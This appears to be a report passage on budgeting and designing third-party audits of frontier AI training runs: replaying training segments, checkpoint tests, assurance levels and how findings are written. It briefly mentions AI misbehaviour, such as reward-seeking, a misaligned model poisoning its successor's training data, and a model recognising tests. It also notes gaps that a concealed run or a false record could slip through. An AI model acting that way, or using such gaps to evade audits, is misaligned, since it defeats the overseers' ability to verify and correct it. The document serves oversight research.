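The AI models that do the reading may now be the largest expense in an investigation. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. METR estimates that model use over those six days came to about $400,000 in API credits. At an assumed $400,000 per person-year, the three investigators' time on site would have cost about $30,000. Even with a month of writing added, the models would have cost several times as much as the people.

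METR estimates that two months of such work would cost more than $10 million, at least two and a half times as much per day as the six-day investigation. These figures use list prices, but developers usually supply the tokens free, which costs them less than the list price.

### A $5 million audit of the example run

Suppose the auditor has $5 million, about 3 percent of the cost of the example run, and the developer agrees to the audit before training starts. The plan below uses the prices assumed earlier, including $10 per million tokens.

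| When | What the money pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Agreeing on claims and terms; secure equipment; a system for receiving commitments | $0.3 million |
| Before | The ladder of small runs and a paired test of the biology filter | $0.2 million |
| During | Five people inside the developer for six months | $1.0 million |
| During | Replay of pretraining and post-training | $0.85 million |
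| During | Tests on 21 post-training checkpoints | $0.4 million |
| During | AI models to search transcripts, data and logs | $1.0 million |
| After | Tests of the finished model | $0.6 million |
| After | A year of identity checks | $0.05 million |
| After | A second reviewer, who reads the evidence on the premises | $0.1 million |
| Any time | Reserve for following up failed checks | $0.5 million |

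The $0.3 million spent on terms and commitments before training matters most, because some evidence is available only if the two sides arrange it in advance. The developer commits to its code, settings and data, and the auditor then supplies the random number that fixes the data order. They also agree on which checkpoints to save and on a list of checks that neither side can drop alone. The paper on compliance reviews raises the question of how the findings should affect the developer's decisions. The agreement should state, for example, whether training pauses if a replay fails in week six. The auditor should also lodge the loss forecast from the ladder with a third party before pretraining ends, so that nobody can adjust it to match the result.

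To check what happened during training, the auditor spends about $0.5 million replaying some 300 ten-step segments of pretraining, drawn block by block. Another $150,000 goes to setting the tolerance by running 30 segments on each of three types of chip. The remaining $200,000 covers some 280 segments of post-training, including regenerating the model's answers. These samples should reveal a record that is false in 1 percent of places, but they would almost certainly miss a few altered steps. Replaying 100-step segments instead would use up the whole budget. Deterministic training could cost $14 million, so the auditor uses a tolerance unless the developer trains deterministically for its own reasons.

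The checkpoint budget covers the reward-seeking test that Apollo and OpenAI applied to o3, which costs about $223,000 for all 21 checkpoints. It also covers about 17,000 long agent tasks.

At METR's rate of spending, $1 million of model use would last about 15 days, so the team has to ration it. The example run's 20 million post-training transcripts contain 100 billion tokens, and reading them all once would cost the full $1 million. Reading a random quarter would cost $250,000 and still cover about 10,000 transcripts from each of the 500 environments, leaving $750,000 for tracing whatever looks suspicious.

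The budget for the finished model covers 1,000 attempts at each of 50 long tasks, plus some fine-tuning to remove refusals. If every attempt at a task fails, the 3/n rule puts the model's success rate on that task below 0.3 percent, provided the model didn't recognise the test.

The plan covers one run, and the developer could train another in secret. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database listing the chip-hours and purpose of every computing job. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing, the error at Anthropic's recent spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter would be about $600 million, the cost of three and a half example runs. Such a database would show roughly how a company divides its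 computing, but it could not rule out a hidden run.

### If the auditor arrives after training

An auditor who arrives late should start by taking hashes of every record that still exists. The auditor can then detect any changes the developer makes once the questions begin, although the hashes don't show that the records were genuine in the first place.

Replay is then poor value. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, replaying one segment costs $167,000, so the plan's $0.85 million covers five. Replaying five segments gives only a 41 percent chance of exposing a record that is false in a tenth of the run. I would move most of that money to internal records and interviews, because an honest mistake can still show up as a discrepancy between sources that nobody has reconciled. A late start has little effect on the ladder and the filter experiment. It affects the lineage claim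 most, because both methods that could confirm it depend on early commitments.

An auditor who arrives late can still examine how the company operates, including whether its monitoring covers every deployment and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on such controls as on the model itself. But some harm may already have happened. Apollo gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor during internal use. If such a model has already helped to prepare the next model's training data, the auditor should ask to see those data too.

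### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access given at the one before. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Means it requires | What it can miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Finished-model access with raw reasoning and token probabilities; several checkpoints or variants; written statements about training | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
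| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs and data; computing records; staff interviews; a check that the tested model is the deployed one | Undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full internal records and weights; cryptographic "proof of training", which could include replay; monitoring over several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself or with the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
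| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

None of the four lists includes proxy runs, although a ladder of them costs less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit and needs no access to the weights. The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

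Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the samples are representative. The $5 million plan is an AAL-2 audit with one part of AAL-3, because replay tests that assumption for a single run. A larger budget would not raise the plan to AAL-3, because that level covers all of the company's activities for several years and does not allow the company to pay for the audit.

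Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates look low. METR's model use over six days cost as much as an entire AAL-1 audit, and its estimate for two months exceeds what they budget for a year at the highest assurance levels. They say that automation could reduce costs, but also that rising stakes might justify spending more on computing for audits. METR's figures point towards higher spending.

### Writing up a finding

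Readers need to know how much an auditor was allowed to see. At the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that their review is fairly lightweight and rests solely on Anthropic's internal report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes, none of which affected the conclusions. When redactions are heavier, the auditor has to describe them. METR states in its November assessment that its table and notes cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

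The finding should also state what the auditor would have seen if the claim had been false. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for AAL-1 that an auditor with three weeks of API access "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. It states the time and the access, but not how many attempts the auditor made. An imaginary finding about the example run shows a more complete version.

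| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | No grader received the model's reasoning during post-training, except in two listed environments |
| Access | Graders and transcripts from steps 1 to 14,000 of 20,000; interviews with nine engineers; no staff messages |
| Test | In one transcript from each of 500 environments, the auditor removed the mention of a shortcut from the reasoning and ran the grader five more times |
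| If the claim were false | The score would have changed in an unlisted environment. The test could not have detected a penalty that began after step 14,000 |
| Result | The score changed only in the two listed environments. The claim holds for steps 1 to 14,000; the auditor has no finding on the rest |
| Redactions | The developer removed the names of 40 environments, which does not affect the result |
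| Lapses | When the developer trains the model further |

The last row follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues that findings should state the conditions they depend on and expire when those conditions change. If the developer fine-tunes the example model a week after the audit, the finding still describes the model the auditor examined, but customers no longer use that model.
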